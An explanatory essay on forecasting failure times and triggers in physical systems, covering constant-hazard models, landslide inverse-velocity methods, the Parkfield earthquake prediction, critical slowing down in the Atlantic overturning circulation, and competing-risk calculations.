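If a system has a constant failure rate of *h* a year, its chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). That chance falls to 95% after about 0.05/*h* years and to 5% after about 3/*h* years, so the system has a 90% chance of failing between those two times. The later time is 58 times the earlier one for every value of *h*, so even a forecaster who knows the rate exactly cannot narrow the range.

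For the Key Bridge, the range is about 18 to 1,026 years. If the true rate is double the calculated one, the range is 9 to 513 years, which is still too wide to predict a date.

A system with a constant failure rate is also never overdue. A bridge with the Key Bridge's failure rate that has already stood for 400 years will last another 342 years on average, the same as a new one. The forecaster can only give the chance of failure within a stated period, called the forecast horizon. For the Key Bridge, that chance was 2.9% over ten years and 8.4% over thirty.

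### Steady wear

Suppose a sea wall will fail once the beach in front of it has gone. The beach is 10 metres wide and loses 1 metre a year on average, although storms take more in some years and calm seas return sand in others. Write *m* for the margin, *v* for the average speed at which it shrinks, and σ² for the variance that random gains and losses add each year. Mathematicians call the moment when the margin first reaches zero the first-passage time. If the random changes are independent from year to year, then

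mean time = *m*/*v*

standard deviation ÷ mean time = √(σ²/(*mv*))

With *m* = 10, *v* = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the mean time to failure is 10 years and the relative spread is √0.05, or about 0.22, so the standard deviation is 2.2 years. Ninety per cent of such walls would fail between 6.8 and 14 years from now. The upper limit is about twice the lower one, whereas with rare shocks it was 58 times the lower one. The range is narrower here because steady losses grow in proportion to time, while random ones partly cancel and grow only with the square root of time.

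The forecast improves as the beach narrows. With 2.5 metres left, the mean time is 2.5 years and the standard deviation is 1.1 years.

These figures assume the forecaster knows the speed. Five years of measurements would leave a standard error of about 0.3 metres a year in the average loss, so the true speed could easily be 0.7 or 1.3 metres a year, which would make the mean time 14 or 8 years. For a beach with a short record, this error matters at least as much as the storms to come.

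Many systems wear and also suffer shocks, and for them the margin divided by the speed at which it shrinks, *m*/*v*, is closer to an upper limit on the time to failure than to a forecast. The earlier example had a margin of 6 and two shocks a year with an average size of 1. If its margin also shrinks by 0.1 a year, *m*/*v* is 60 years, but the system will almost certainly fail sooner, because smaller and smaller shocks become large enough to break it. Half of such systems would fail within 27 years, while more than half the margin remains, and 90% of failures would come between 7 and 41 years.

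### Many small disturbances

Some systems fail without a large shock or a shrinking margin. Lawrence and colleagues' picture of a ball in a bowl can illustrate this. Suppose something shakes the bowl constantly, but never hard enough for one push to send the ball over the rim. The ball keeps rolling back until enough pushes in the same direction happen to come close together and carry it over.

In 1940 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long such an escape takes on average. When the barrier is high compared with the noise,

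mean time ≈ τ₀ × *e*^(Δ*U*/*D*)

where Δ*U* is the height of the barrier, *D* is the strength of the noise, and τ₀ is roughly the time the ball takes to roll back, which depends on how sharply the bowl curves at the bottom and the rim.

Because the mean time to failure grows exponentially with Δ*U*/*D*, a small error in the margin causes a large error in the forecast time. If τ₀ is one day, the mean time is 22 years when Δ*U*/*D* is 9, 60 years when it is 10, and 164 years when it is 11. An error in the distance to the rim has an even larger effect, because the height of a bowl with parabolic sides grows with the square of that distance. If the rim is 10% closer than the planner believed, the barrier is 19% lower and the mean time is 9 years instead of 60.

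Individual escape times also vary exponentially around the mean, so the 58-fold range comes on top of any error in the mean. If the bowl's shape stays the same, there is no sign that the ball is about to leave. If the bowl is getting shallower, the ball may return more slowly after each push, which is called critical slowing down.

### Extrapolating an accelerating slope

Rock under load contains a vast number of small barriers of this kind. Heat vibrations help tiny cracks grow, and nobody can predict when a given crack will advance. But a mountainside has so many cracks that together they produce a measurable movement, called creep. Each piece that breaks passes its load to its neighbours, which then break sooner. As collapse approaches, the slope speeds up, and engineers can use the acceleration to estimate when it will fail.

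The standard way to do this comes from the Japanese researcher Fukuzono, who in 1985 made small slopes of sand and loam collapse under artificial rain. Intrieri, Carlà and Gigli, in *Forecasting the time of failure of landslides at slope-scale*, describe it as by far the simplest and most widely used. Three years later Voight put the idea in a more general form:

acceleration = *A* × (velocity)^α

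*A* and α are constants that the engineer fits to the data, and for most slopes α is close to 2. With α = 2, the inverse of the velocity, 1/velocity, falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the time of failure, when the velocity would in theory be infinite. Two measurements are enough to draw the line. If Λ₁ and Λ₂ are the inverse velocities at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, the failure time is

*t*_f = (*t*₂Λ₁ − *t*₁Λ₂) / (Λ₁ − Λ₂)

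Suppose a slope moves 5 millimetres a day on day 0 and 10 millimetres a day on day 10. The inverse velocities are 0.2 and 0.1 days per millimetre, so the forecast is collapse on day *t*_f = (10 × 0.2 − 0 × 0.1) / (0.2 − 0.1) = 20. The engineer can check this on day 15, when the slope should be moving 20 millimetres a day if the forecast is right.

A 10% error in the second speed would move the forecast to day 18 or to day 22 or 23. The same percentage error on day 15 would move it by less than a day. Real measurements are noisier than this, so engineers average the speeds over several readings and fit a line through many points. Intrieri and Gigli found that the average of all the forecasts made since the acceleration began can be more accurate than the newest forecast.

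More fundamentally, the method works only after the slope has begun to accelerate. On the Hochvogel in the Alps, a wide crack above the summit path separates at least 200,000 cubic metres of rock from the rest of the mountain. Leinauer writes in *When is a rock slope going to fail?* that he cannot say when the rock will fall until a sustained acceleration appears. Some slopes also accelerate and then slow down without collapsing. Rain can cause this by speeding up a slope for a few days, which breaks the assumption in Voight's equation that outside conditions stay constant.

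Lei and Sornette (2026), in *Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems*, try to forecast failure earlier. Creep usually slows before it speeds up, and they compared the time of slowest movement with the time of failure in rock, glass, paper, landslides and glaciers. Measured from the start of creep, the time to failure was about 1.5 times the time to slowest movement, across five orders of magnitude.

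This regularity gives only a rough forecast for any single slope. At Veslemannen in Norway, the last episode of creep began on 14 August 2019 and was slowest after 9 days. By the rule, the slope should have collapsed on about day 14, but it collapsed on day 22. Lei and Sornette's basalt specimen also lasted longer than the rule implies, 1,480 minutes instead of about 1,090. Every case in the data ended in failure, so the study cannot show how often a slope slows, speeds up and then survives. Lei and Sornette expect false alarms, since heavy rainfall can restart the creep, and the timing must then start again.

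### Bingham Canyon and Blatten

The Bingham Canyon copper mine in Utah is a pit more than 970 metres deep. Around the beginning of 2013, radar and survey instruments showed that its north-eastern wall was moving. The mine's engineers predicted the wall's failure about two months ahead, according to *The 2013 Bingham Canyon mine failure* (Petley, 2017), which draws on an account by Brad Ross, who led a planning team there.

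The company removed a visitor centre from the unstable ground. On 10 April the movement became so strong that the company evacuated the area and announced that failure was imminent. The first slide came about seven hours later, at 9:30 p.m., and a second followed an hour and a half later, but nobody was hurt. *Massive landslide at Utah copper mine generates wealth of geophysical data* (Pankow, Moore and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the two slides left 65 million cubic metres of debris, probably more than any other non-volcanic landslide in modern North American history.

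The engineers were much less successful in forecasting how the wall would fail. They expected it to fail like the smaller slides they had seen in the pit. Instead, an upper block of rock pushed a lower one outwards along a weak fault, and the debris travelled farther and faster than they had planned for. The debris hit three mining shovels and more than a dozen haul trucks that they had left where they thought the equipment would be safe.

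Satellite data show that little of the wall's movement was useful for predicting when it would fail. In *Assessment of historic InSAR monitoring data prior to the Manefay Slide*, Williams, Ross and colleagues (2019) reanalysed old radar images and found that the wall was already moving in 2008. It slowed in 2009 and 2010, then sped up again. Anyone who had extrapolated the 2008 movement could have raised the alarm years too early. But Williams and colleagues think the data might have helped the mine better estimate how the wall would fail and how much of it would come down.

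An unstable mountain peak above the Birch Glacier threatened Blatten, a village in the Swiss Alps. Observers noticed the instability about two weeks before part of the peak collapsed, according to the fact-checking site Science Feedback. Most residents left under evacuation orders on 19 May 2025. Rock piled up on the glacier until it gave way under the weight on 28 May, burying the village in ice and debris. A 64-year-old shepherd outside the evacuation zone died, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Blatten glacier collapse*.

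The authorities at Blatten needed to know that the glacier was likely to collapse soon, not that it would collapse on 28 May. *How Switzerland's Birch glacier collapsed* (Millard, 2025) reports that experts knew days ahead that a collapse was likely. People can stay out of their homes for nine days. If the warning had been equally firm but the wait had been nine years, the evacuation would probably have failed long before the collapse.

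Other slopes and glaciers may give less warning. *Climate warming and stability of cold hanging glaciers* (2011) models the largest known icefall in the Alps, at Altels in 1895, and concludes that a glacier whose frozen base is gradually warming may show no visible signs until a few days before it collapses. Warnings in mines have sometimes come earlier. Rose and Hungr's *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines* describes three large slope failures that the inverse-velocity method predicted between two weeks and three months ahead. These successes show that the method can work on real slopes, but not how often it gives false alarms.

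### Parkfield

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, a town on California's San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average interval was 22 years, and the last few earthquakes looked almost identical on seismographs. If steady loading determines when any earthquake happens, it should have done so at Parkfield.

Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, assumed that plate movement loads the fault at Parkfield by 2.8 centimetres a year, that each earthquake releases 60 centimetres of slip, and that the fault breaks when the stress reaches a fixed threshold. At that rate, the fault takes about 21 years to reload after an earthquake. The 1934 earthquake had come a decade early, perhaps because a foreshock set it off, so they left it out when they fitted a line to the dates. Their model allowed for early earthquakes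 but not late ones. It gave a date of 1988.0, plus or minus 5.2 years with 95% confidence, and they forecast that the next earthquake would come before 1993.

The Parkfield earthquake came on 28 September 2004. Under the model, the fault had by then stored about 107 centimetres of slip, nearly twice the amount expected to rupture it.

Past earthquakes already gave reason to doubt the model. The earthquakes of 1922 and 1934 released similar amounts of slip, so the fault should have taken about as long to reload after each. But the next earthquake came 12 years after the first and 32 years after the second. Bakun and Lindh reported this discrepancy and added the early trigger to explain it.

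Several things could make a forecast based on the fault's loading get the date wrong. Bakun and Lindh inferred the stress from surface movements and past slip, because the part of the fault that sticks is 3 to 8 kilometres underground. They thought that an earthquake generally leaves some stress in place, so the stress at the start of each cycle is uncertain. The threshold may also change from one cycle to the next. Neighbouring earthquakes add or remove stress too. One of magnitude 6.7 struck Coalinga, 40 kilometres away, in 1983, and Bakun and Lindh said they did not know how it would affect the timing at Parkfield.

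Leaving out 1934 also made the forecast look far more precise than the record justified. The five intervals have a standard deviation of about 7 years. If they follow a bell curve, a standard 95% range for the next earthquake runs from about 1967 to 2010. That range includes 2004 but is too wide to plan around. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* argues more broadly that the idea of a fault repeating the same earthquake rests on selected data and has failed comprehensive tests.

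The experiment did test short-term warning well. Seismologists had installed lasers that could detect a change of a millimetre over several kilometres, along with strain gauges in boreholes. If the fault had begun to slip noticeably in the days before the earthquake, they would have had a good chance of detecting it. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, report no obvious precursors and conclude that reliable short-term prediction was not yet possible.

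### Whether large earthquakes give usable warning

Researchers have since looked for signals too faint to detect at a single fault. Bletery and Nocquet combined GPS records from 3,026 stations in the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station, they calculated which way the ground should move if the fault had begun to slip slowly, and measured how well the actual movement matched. The combined match increased over the last two hours before the earthquakes.

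The signal may be an artefact of errors shared by GPS stations in the same region, because it disappears when analysts remove that shared noise. Bletery (2025), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, confirms that it disappears but does not accept that this refutes the result. Even if the signal is real, it appeared only in the sum of thousands of records. The geophysicist Roland Bürgmann, quoted in SciTechDaily, doubts that anyone could measure it before an individual earthquake accurately enough to give a useful warning.

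In a 2026 study from the GFZ research centre in Potsdam, Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues sorted small earthquakes into families that were close in place, time and size, then had a machine-learning program group the families without telling it what a precursor looks like. They found families that were unusually concentrated and interacted strongly before three of five large earthquakes. Arab 48's *خوارزميّات تنبّؤيّة* (2026) gives the lead times as about eight months at Kahramanmaraş in Turkey, one month at L'Aquila in Italy and two weeks at Iquique in Chile. They found no such pattern before Amatrice in 2016 or Noto in 2024, according to enikos.gr's *Σεισμικός «Κώδικας Ντα Βίντσι»*.

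A planner who saw such a pattern would not know whether to expect an earthquake in two weeks, in eight months or not at all. The team has not yet measured how often the pattern appears without an earthquake, and the method's usefulness depends on that rate. Suppose a region has one large earthquake every 200 years, and the method detects three in five of them but raises a false alarm in 1% of months. Over 200 years it would raise 24 false alarms and, on average, 0.6 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 40 would be correct.

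In the most impressive recent result, an earthquake followed within three months in 83% of 12 flagged areas, according to UA.News' *Scientists report 83% match rate in China earthquake study*. A Chinese-led team had chosen the areas by looking for ring-shaped disturbances in seismic, magnetic and atmospheric data. The calculated epicentres were wrong by 280 kilometres on average. A circle with that radius is about as large as the United Kingdom, and in a seismically active region it may well contain an earthquake in any three months. Without knowing how often earthquakes follow in areas picked at random, we cannot conclude from the 83% that the method works.

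Large earthquakes may therefore have precursors, and some probably do, but nobody has shown that these can be used to predict an earthquake. Forecasters can still estimate the chance of one over decades, as with other rare shocks.

### How to tell which case a system resembles

A planner should first compare the margin with the largest single shock the system might plausibly face, then plot the margin over time. The table shows what she can conclude.

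| What the planner finds | What drives the failure | What she can forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One shock could use up the margin, and the margin is not shrinking | Rare shocks | The chance of failure within a stated period |
| The margin is shrinking, and √(σ²/(*mv*)) is well below 1 | Steady wear | A date, with a standard deviation |
| Small disturbances never stop, the system recovers from each, and there is no trend | Accumulated noise | At best, whether the average wait is years, decades or centuries |
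| Movement or damage is speeding up, and its inverse speed is falling towards zero | Damage that causes more damage | A date, usually days to months ahead |

A system can fit more than one row. If the margin is shrinking and a single shock could also exceed it, the planner should recalculate the yearly chance of failure as the margin falls, rather than wait for the date when wear alone would use it up. For slopes, *A Unified Conceptual Framework for Gravitational Instabilities* (Faillettaz, 2026) rates predictability as moderate to high in models where internal damage builds up, but low to moderate in those where rain or another outside force pushes the slope past a threshold.

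As another check, a planner who has dates for several past failures can divide the standard deviation of the intervals between them by the average interval. Rare shocks at a constant rate give a ratio of about 1, and the beach example gives 0.22. Parkfield's six intervals, including the one that ended in 2004, give 0.38, so the earthquakes there are more regular than chance but less regular than the 1985 forecast assumed. With so few intervals, the ratio is only a rough guide.

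Where there are no past failures, the planner can test her own forecasts by writing down the predicted date each time she measures the margin. If wear is reducing the margin and she has the rate about right, the predicted date will shift only a little as it approaches. If she predicted failure in five years in 2016 and still predicts it in five years in 2026, her model is wrong, and she should give a yearly chance of failure instead of a date.

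## Reading warning signals from the system itself

For many systems, nobody can measure the margin directly. For example, nobody knows how much fresh water the North Atlantic can take in before its circulation stops, and nobody can find out by experiment. Researchers can look for warning signs indirectly by watching how a system recovers from constant small disturbances. If it recovers more and more slowly, it may be nearing a threshold. Two researchers have used this sign, called critical slowing down, to forecast that a major system of Atlantic currents will collapse around the middle of this century. Others have replied that the data cannot support any date.

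### How critical slowing down works

The ball in the bowl recovers from a push at a rate α, so after a time Δ the disturbance has shrunk to *e*^(−αΔ) of its original size. After a month, 37% of the disturbance remains if α is 1 per month, and 90% remains if α is 0.1 per month.

An analyst rarely sees one clean push, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. But she can calculate the correlation between each reading and the next, which comes to the same number:

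φ = *e*^(−αΔ)

As the bowl gets shallower, α falls towards zero and φ rises towards 1. The fluctuations also grow, because the effects of earlier pushes last longer and add to those of new ones. If the pushes have a constant strength σ, the variance of the readings is σ²/(2α), so the variance grows tenfold when α falls from 1 to 0.1.

Thompson and Sieber (2010), in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst subtracts any slow trend from the record, then takes a window of readings and fits a line that predicts each reading from the one before. The slope of the line is φ, and the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances is α = −ln(φ)/Δ, where Δ is the time between readings. The analyst then moves the window forward and repeats the calculation. If α is falling, the analyst can extrapolate it to estimate the date when it will reach zero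 and the system will tip.

That date depends on the kind of threshold the analyst assumes. Most studies assume a fold, in which the bottom of the bowl and its rim move together until they meet and the bowl disappears. If the load rises steadily, α² falls in a straight line as the system approaches a fold. α itself falls in a straight line if the system is approaching a Hopf bifurcation, a threshold at which it starts to swing back and forth instead of settling. Suppose α was 0.8 in 2000 and 0.6 in 2020. From these two measurements, the analyst would forecast the threshold for 2046 if she assumed a fold and for 2080 if she assumed a Hopf bifurcation.

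### What slowing down can foresee

A system can tip, or change abruptly to a different state, in three ways, and slower recovery from disturbances gives reliable warning of only one, bifurcation-induced tipping. In this kind of tipping, a slowly changing load makes the system's current state less stable until the system can no longer stay in it. Recovery slows along the way, and an analyst can detect that.

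In noise-induced tipping, random pushes carry the ball over the rim of the bowl, as in Kramers' escape problem. A bowl of constant shape gives no warning before this happens. If the bowl is also getting shallower, the analyst can see that an escape is becoming more likely, but not when it will happen.

Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change faster than the system can follow. If someone jerks a bowl sideways, the ball inside can end up outside it even though the bowl is as deep as ever. A load can also exceed the threshold briefly without causing failure, if it comes back down before the system has had time to tip. To forecast either outcome, an analyst has to know how the load will change, and she cannot infer that from past fluctuations.

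Even for a slow approach to a threshold, the method depends on four assumptions, which Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, set out:

1. The system passes slowly through a threshold at which a steady state loses its stability.
2. The random disturbances are simple in form and small.
3. There are enough good readings, at short enough intervals, to estimate the recovery rate.
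4. The system is already close enough to the threshold for the standard equation of that kind of threshold to describe it, and the load changes slowly and in a consistent direction.

If the disturbances get stronger, for instance, the variance rises while the bowl stays the same. Readings from a slow system also resemble each other and so hold less information, which means more data are needed to estimate the variance well. With the same amount of data, the estimate gets worse as the system nears the threshold. A formula in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) implies that a variance estimated from 100 months of data has a standard error of about 14% when α is 1 a month and about 45% when α is 0.1.

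Du Plessis and colleagues point out that analysts often have no clear way to check these assumptions and no accepted way to calculate the probability that they hold. The error bars on a forecast date don't include this uncertainty.

### Scoring a warning

A warning that a system will tip "at some point" can never turn out to be wrong. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can measure the skill of such a warning, and that a forecast should say whether the system will tip within a stated horizon, such as 20 years. Each forecast then has one of four outcomes. An alarm is a hit if the system tips within the horizon and a false alarm if it doesn't. If there is no alarm, the forecast is a miss if the system tips within the horizon and a correct all-clear otherwise.

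The analyst also has to choose an alarm level. She might extrapolate α² to the end of the horizon and sound the alarm if the result is below some value. A high value catches more of the systems that tip but raises more false alarms. Suppose she tries two levels on 200 simulated systems, half of which tip within the horizon:

| Alarm level | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
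|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 10 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Strict | 60 | 40 | 5 | 0.55 |

The last column is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who guesses. The strict level scores slightly higher, but someone who would lose far more from a miss than from a false alarm should prefer the sensitive level. To judge the method independently of the alarm level, researchers plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every level and measure the area under the curve. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen system that tips gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

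Calculating these scores requires cases in which no failure occurred. Thompson and Sieber report a study of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, including the end of the last ice age and the drying of North Africa about 5,000 years ago. The records showed significant slowing down before all eight, a hit rate of 100%. But as with Lei and Sornette's creep data, the study included only cases that tipped, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

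### Tests with known outcomes

Simulations solve this problem because a researcher can run some systems that tip and others that don't. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, ran 1,000 simulations for each test. In the simplest test, the threshold was at a load of 2, and the load rose smoothly from 0 to either 1 or 3. For each forecast time and horizon, they compared 100 runs that tipped within the horizon with 100 that did not. Close to the threshold and over a short horizon, extrapolating α² separated the two groups well. Skill fell quickly with longer horizons or earlier forecasts, even though this system met all the method's assumptions.

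When the load instead rose and then fell back, with a peak of either 1.5 or 2.5, forecasting skill was much lower, even at the best times and horizons. The system weakens in the same way as the load rises toward either peak, so an analyst who extrapolates the trend will predict tipping in both cases.

The worst results came from cascades, in which a slow upstream system tips and pushes a faster downstream one over its own threshold. There was still some warning when the upstream system affected the downstream one all along. When it did so only while tipping, the forecasts for the downstream system were no better than random guesses. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that Greenland's ice and the Atlantic circulation could be related in this second way, because meltwater flow into the ocean would peak while the ice sheet was collapsing.

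The method in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) uses only the variance. Near a threshold, the variance should rise ever more steeply along a known type of curve, and the point where the curve goes to infinity is an estimate of the threshold. After each new reading, the method compares how well this curve and a straight line fit the data, and it raises an alarm when the curve fits much better three times in a row.

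The method detected between 93% and 100% of the approaching thresholds in seven simulated set-ups, each run 100 times. It raised no false alarms in 100 runs of each of two systems without a threshold, so by the rule for records without failures, its false-alarm rate in each is probably below 3%. In one of these two systems the variance rose in a straight line, which is the alternative that the method compares with its curve. A system whose variance accelerates for some other reason would therefore be a harder test.

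Masuda's results also count against a simpler test that many studies use, which measures only how steadily the variance rises, on a scale up to 1. The system with the straight-line rise and no threshold scored 0.87, higher than the 0.78 for a system that was approaching a threshold.

Locating the threshold went much less well. Masuda counted an estimate as accurate if it missed by no more than a tenth of the distance between the starting load and the threshold. Between 21% and 91% of the estimates met this standard, depending on the system. The earliest alarms, which would be the most useful to a planner, tended to put the threshold too close. The estimate is a level of load, so the planner also needs to know how fast the load is rising to turn it into a date.

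These conditions favored the method, because each run had up to 50 levels of load with 100 readings at each, and the system had settled before the readings began. Masuda did not try the method on real data, because there is little experimental evidence so far that variance near real thresholds rises as the theory predicts.

Laboratory populations are more realistic because the organisms are alive, though the experimenter still controls the load. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) fed each population of *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, about 300 prey a day for 18 days. They then changed the food supply in four ways and tracked the number of predators and their body size over 45 days. Combining body size with the usual signals from population counts improved the prediction of collapse.

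Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, gradually added a pollutant to populations of *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism, until they collapsed, and tracked individuals with an automated system. Theory predicted that behaviour would change first, then body shape and size, and finally the number of organisms. The populations did respond in a predictable sequence, including a drop in swimming speed. Their numbers changed last, so counts alone would have missed the earlier signals.

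Outside the lab, disturbances are messier and nobody controls the load. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested warning signals on records from real lakes and found them of limited use (*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*). Machine learning may help, since programs trained on many simulated examples can detect patterns that don't show up in variance and correlation. But Du Plessis and colleagues warn that such programs still raise false alarms, especially on systems unlike those in their training data.

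### Warnings that come after the point of no return

When the load changes quickly, a system lags behind it, so the stable state may already have vanished while the system is still near where that state used to be. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) shows this lag in a simple model whose load rises steadily through a fold. Across 10,000 simulations, the correlation and the variance rose sharply only long after the load had passed the threshold. A forecaster with one real record would see even less of this rise, because removing the trend from each window also removes part of the signal.

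"No return" here means that the system will tip if the load stays where it is. Reducing the load fast enough may still allow the system to recover, so a late warning can still be useful. For the climate, though, the lag is likely to be large because greenhouse gases are building up quickly compared with how fast the deep ocean responds.

Lohmann adds that slowing down does not reveal which state comes next. In simulations, the Greenland ice sheet has four alternative stable states, including ones in which only the north or only the south has collapsed. A forecaster who detected slowing down there would not know whether to expect a partial or a complete collapse. She would need a detailed model of the ice sheet to find out, and warning signals were attractive mainly because they seemed to make such a model unnecessary.

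### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. If it collapsed, the North Atlantic region would probably cool and rainfall patterns would shift around the world. In many models, the circulation has a threshold because the northward flow brings the salt that makes the water dense enough to sink. A weaker flow brings less salt and so weakens further.

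Instruments have measured the Atlantic overturning circulation continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used the sea surface temperature of a region in the northern Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming, then calculated variance and autocorrelation in 50-year windows. Both had risen above their normal range by about 1970 and stayed there. Assuming a fold and a load that has risen steadily since 1924, they extrapolated to the year when the circulation would reach the threshold. One method gave 2057. Another, which they consider more accurate, gave 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109.

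That range is too narrow. They obtained it by simulating their fitted model 1,000 times and re-estimating the date each time, so it covers random variation within the model but not the possibility that the model is wrong. They acknowledge that other mechanisms could increase the uncertainty. In one of their own checks, subtracting the global average once instead of twice moved the estimate to 2123, outside the original range, and gave a new range of 2075 to 2288. They subtracted it twice because this best matched other estimates of the circulation, but those estimates cover only 1957 to 2004.

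The signal also comes late. Under the first set of estimates, a 50-year window can reliably show the rise in variance only from about 60 years before the threshold, and from about 20 years before it, random variation could tip the circulation at any time. The window also lags behind the present, since one that ends in 2020 describes the average state of the circulation around 1995.

Ben Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, replied that historical data cannot be used to predict when the circulation will cross a threshold, even if it is approaching one. Part of the problem is the temperature record. Its coverage has changed over time, and the compilers had to fill the gaps. Filling and smoothing can change both variance and correlation, so an apparent loss of stability may come partly from how the compilers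 assembled the data.

Ben Yami and colleagues make the stronger argument about the date. The forecast moves by 58 years when the analyst changes one correction, so it is not a basis for planning around 2065. But their reply doesn't show that the circulation is safe. Whether it is losing stability is a separate question, and the evidence as of 2026 is still mixed.

Some newer evidence supports a loss of stability. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports slowing down in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic, in observations and in climate models. The models match the observed decline only when they warm beyond the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests that they make the overturning circulation too stable. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* uses the shells of long-lived clams and their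 relatives, a record that doesn't depend on ships' thermometers, and finds a recent loss of stability and an earlier one about a century ago. The circulation did not collapse after the earlier episode, so the recent one does not prove that it will collapse now.

Lohmann is more sceptical. In some simulated collapses, as many regions show falling variance as rising variance, and in several models the strength of the circulation itself gives no warning. An analyst who searches enough regions will find a signal somewhere. Climate models also do not support a forecast of collapse by mid-century. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, published in June 2026, notes that current models consistently project that the circulation will weaken until 2100, but that the UN's climate panel found no abrupt collapse this century in any of them. The panel has only medium confidence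 in that finding, down from high confidence in earlier assessments.

Collecting more years of data will improve the warnings only slowly. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found that critical slowing down provided up to 250 years' warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The temperature record that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used covers 150 years.

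A physical sign specific to the Atlantic might be easier to recognise than a change in variance. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes an ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras, North Carolina, jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the overturning circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward trend there since 1993. A jump of that size would be hard to miss, but so far only one simulation links it to a collapse.

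Forecasters can also estimate the chance of a collapse within a stated period instead of predicting its date. Du Plessis and colleagues cite a study that used a simple model of the Atlantic as a few connected boxes of water. It estimated a 15% chance that random variation in fresh water would cause a partial collapse within 100 years. A model this simple is weak support for the number, but a planner can at least compare the estimate with other risks over the same period.

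## Forecasting which event will trigger the failure

Slower recovery can be a sign that a lake or an ocean current is getting closer to failure, but it doesn't show which disturbance will cause the failure. To forecast the trigger, a planner has to study the possible disturbances as well as the system. She can list the possible triggers and estimate how often each would cause a failure, or start from the failure and work back to the events most likely to produce it. Either way, the forecast depends on how she categorizes events, and it leaves out any kind she has not thought of.

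### Competing triggers

Suppose a pumping station keeps a low-lying town dry, and three things can stop it. The power goes out three times a year, but the backup generator fails to start only once in a hundred tries. A flood high enough to flow over the station's wall comes once a century on average. The pumps break down too badly for a quick repair about six times a century.

The chance that a given trigger comes first is its own failure rate, *h*_i, divided by the total, *H*:

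P(trigger *i* comes first) = *h*_i / *H*

| Trigger | Shocks per year | Chance that a shock stops the station | Failures per year | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | 3 | 1% | 0.03 | 30% |
| Flood over the wall | 0.01 | 100% | 0.01 | 10% |
| Pump breakdown | 0.06 | 100% | 0.06 | 60% |

The total is 0.10 failures a year, or one every ten years on average. Power cuts make up 98% of the shocks but would cause less than a third of the failures, so a planner who ranked triggers by how often they happen would fix the wrong one first. If the town bought pumps that never broke, the total would fall to 0.04 failures a year, or one every 25 years on average. The flood's share of failures would then rise from 10% to 25%, although the flood risk itself would be unchanged.

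With constant rates, the time of a failure carries no information about its cause. The chance that trigger *i* stops the station in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is

*h*_i *e*^(−*Ht*) d*t* = (*h*_i / *H*) × *H* *e*^(−*Ht*) d*t*

The term *h*_i / *H* on the right is the trigger's share and does not contain *t*. The rest describes the time of failure and is the same for every trigger. If the station fails, there is a 10% chance that a flood triggered the failure, whether it happens next week or in thirty years.

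This rule doesn't hold when parts wear out. If the pumps' failure rate is 0.01 times their age in years, the pumps account for a third of the total failure rate at two years old and 83% at twenty. The power supply is therefore the more likely cause of an early failure, but the pumps become the more likely cause as they age.

The calculation also assumes that the triggers occur independently. A single storm can both flood the river and cut the power, so adding the two rates would count that failure twice. The planner should list such storms as a separate trigger with its own rate. This trigger can also include floods that would have stayed below the wall if the pumps had kept running.

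### Searching backwards from failure

Many combinations of high load and low capacity can make a structure fail. In 1974 the engineers Michael Hasofer and Niels Lind published a way to find the most likely one. The engineer measures each uncertain quantity in standard deviations from its average and plots the combinations on a graph, with the averages at the centre and a boundary between the combinations that cause failure and those that don't. If the quantities follow bell curves, combinations farther from the centre are less likely. The point on the boundary nearest the centre is therefore the most probable failure point, and its distance from the centre is the reliability index β.

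Take the variable roof design, with an average capacity of 150 tonnes, an average load of 100, and standard deviations of 22.5 and 25. Its β is about 1.49. The load at the most probable failure point is

average *S* + β σ_S² / √(σ_R² + σ_S²) = 100 + 1.49 × 25² / 33.6 ≈ 128 tonnes.

The most likely way for the roof to fail is for a load about 1.1 standard deviations above average to coincide with a capacity about 1.0 standard deviation below average. An extreme snowfall of 150 tonnes on a roof of normal strength is less than half as likely.

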